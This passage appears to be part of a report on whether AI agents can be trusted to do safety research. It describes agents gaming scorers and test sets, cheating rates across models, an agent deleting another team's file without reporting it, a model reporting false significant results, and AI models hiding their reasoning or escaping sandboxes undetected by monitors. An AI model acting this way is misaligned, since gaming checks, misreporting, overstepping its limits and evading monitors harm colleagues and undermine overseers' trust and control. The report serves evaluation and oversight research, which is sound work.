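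None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

Running a program is a sensible way to test it, but it uses neither the weak teacher nor the student's own knowledge, so a high score obtained this way is no evidence about how to supervise a stronger model. That is why Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit. Even there, the agents could query the test set as often as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that this in effect made it a validation set. The 0.97 therefore includes a selection effect of unknown size.

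Tests on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the methods to the maths and coding tasks, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's unaided predictions, worked on maths but failed on coding, where those predictions were much weaker.

Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, since they tried only one way of asking it to compare replies. That may be right, but until someone tests it, the evidence for these methods comes from small models.

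### A stricter second study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner closed several of these loopholes in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change afterwards, and a monitor compared the paper with the code.

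The score combined three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. The researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 53% with an ordinary mean, but zero with a geometric mean. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

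For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues used this hidden benchmark to choose which method to test on the larger models, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, a tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

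This is much stronger evidence than the 0.97, but beating an untrained model is a weak test. The models, including the enlarged versions, had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The researchers also ran agents on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but those agents worked directly to improve the Petri score, so it was no longer an independent test.

The comparison with humans favours the agents for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the ideas covered. But each winning agent method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues note that the highest of so many noisy scores is biased upwards, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

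### Which models cheat

How closely an agent needs watching depends partly on its model. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

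| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

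These differences are large enough to affect the choice of model, but the test covers only part of what a researcher needs to know. Deleting a colleague's file is a different fault from reporting a wrong number. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of these runs, but when Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for a compelling finding, it reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets with no effect. The scores are also averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, even though a research task might resemble that one scenario.

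Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats the argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important ones. This has some support from an Anthropic study from August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It is less safe to infer from good behavior on small tasks that a model will behave well on important ones, because it may behave differently when more is at stake or when there are no signs of monitoring.

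### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a supervisor could check this text for signs of cheating instead of repeating the experiment, it would save a lot of work.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit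 of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

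The models were following instructions in these tests, so the results don't show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary work. But the trend may well continue. Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they suggest that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

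Even if an agent's reasoning is completely candid, someone still has to test the harness and repeat the measurement to find out whether the result is right. An agent whose harness counts crashed runs as failures may sincerely write that the model under test is incapable, and an agent with a lucky memory layout doesn't know it has one. Reading the reasoning is most useful for questions about intent, such as whether an agent knew it was exploiting the scorer.

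### Whether to delegate safety research

The main argument for giving safety research to agents is a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers have many more promising ideas than they have time to test, and that giving agents the well-defined problems would free people for vaguer and riskier work. Agents are also cheap, costing about $4 an hour to run in the second study, not counting the processors, while the human researchers received $150. Agents can keep a complete record of failed ideas, which people seldom publish. Wen and colleagues also found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have.

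Chen and colleagues add that this kind of work is comparatively safe to delegate because a benchmark determines whether a method works. By contrast, they summarise an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous when people have to judge its results, because they may miss its mistakes.

Critics of delegation can point out that many of the hardest safety questions have no score. Nobody has an answer key for whether a model is concealing what it knows, or for whether people can reliably supervise a system more capable than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggests how agents might do on such questions. In one of its two projects, which came from researchers at AISI, the agent studied how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. With no number to improve, it was poor at deciding what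 evidence would settle the question, and the expert reviewer rejected its paper.

Mistakes also matter more in safety research than in most fields. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists AI safety research as a high-stakes setting alongside critical national infrastructure. If developers rely on a training method that only appears to prevent deception, they may release a model they would otherwise have held back.

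Wen and colleagues propose turning more of the hard questions into ones that can be scored. They expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. A general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would also help with questions that have no score, because people could train strong models using imperfect human judgements.

The main disagreement is about how much research to delegate to agents. The weak-to-strong experiment was an attempt to turn a vague question into a score, and on two of its three tasks the agents raised the score without addressing the question. Their work on the third task, chat, addressed the question better, but only people who understood the question could distinguish this from merely raising the score. So the evidence supports delegating the search for methods when there is a sound score and a fresh test at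 the end. It doesn't yet support letting agents choose the score or decide whether a good score means that the problem is solved.

### How much evidence each decision needs

A rough number is usually enough for choosing the next experiment. But if an agent drops a promising safety method after one weak test, researchers may never return to it, so it is worth doing a few more runs before abandoning an idea than before continuing with it.

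An agent's number needs the full set of checks before it is published as a finding. For a safety method, those checks should include a test on a task and a model that the agent never used in its search, because a method that works on one small model may have no effect distinguishable from noise on a larger one. A paper that reports no failures should state how many runs and how many different prompts it used, and the highest failure rate that the test could have missed.

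A decision to release a model needs the most evidence, since people may be harmed before anyone discovers a mistake in the measurements. One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but even many failures don't show that it can't unless the attempts were strong. Before anyone relies on a low capability score, a skilled team should have tried hard to raise it, with good tools and plenty of time, on a test harness that gives a known solution a passing score. The developer's own agents shouldn't be the only ones to measure it.

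Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid for their agents, 30,000 one-hour runs would cost $660,000. Few teams will run that many long tasks, so for the rarest and most harmful failures a developer also has to limit what the model can access and do, whatever failure rate the tests have found.
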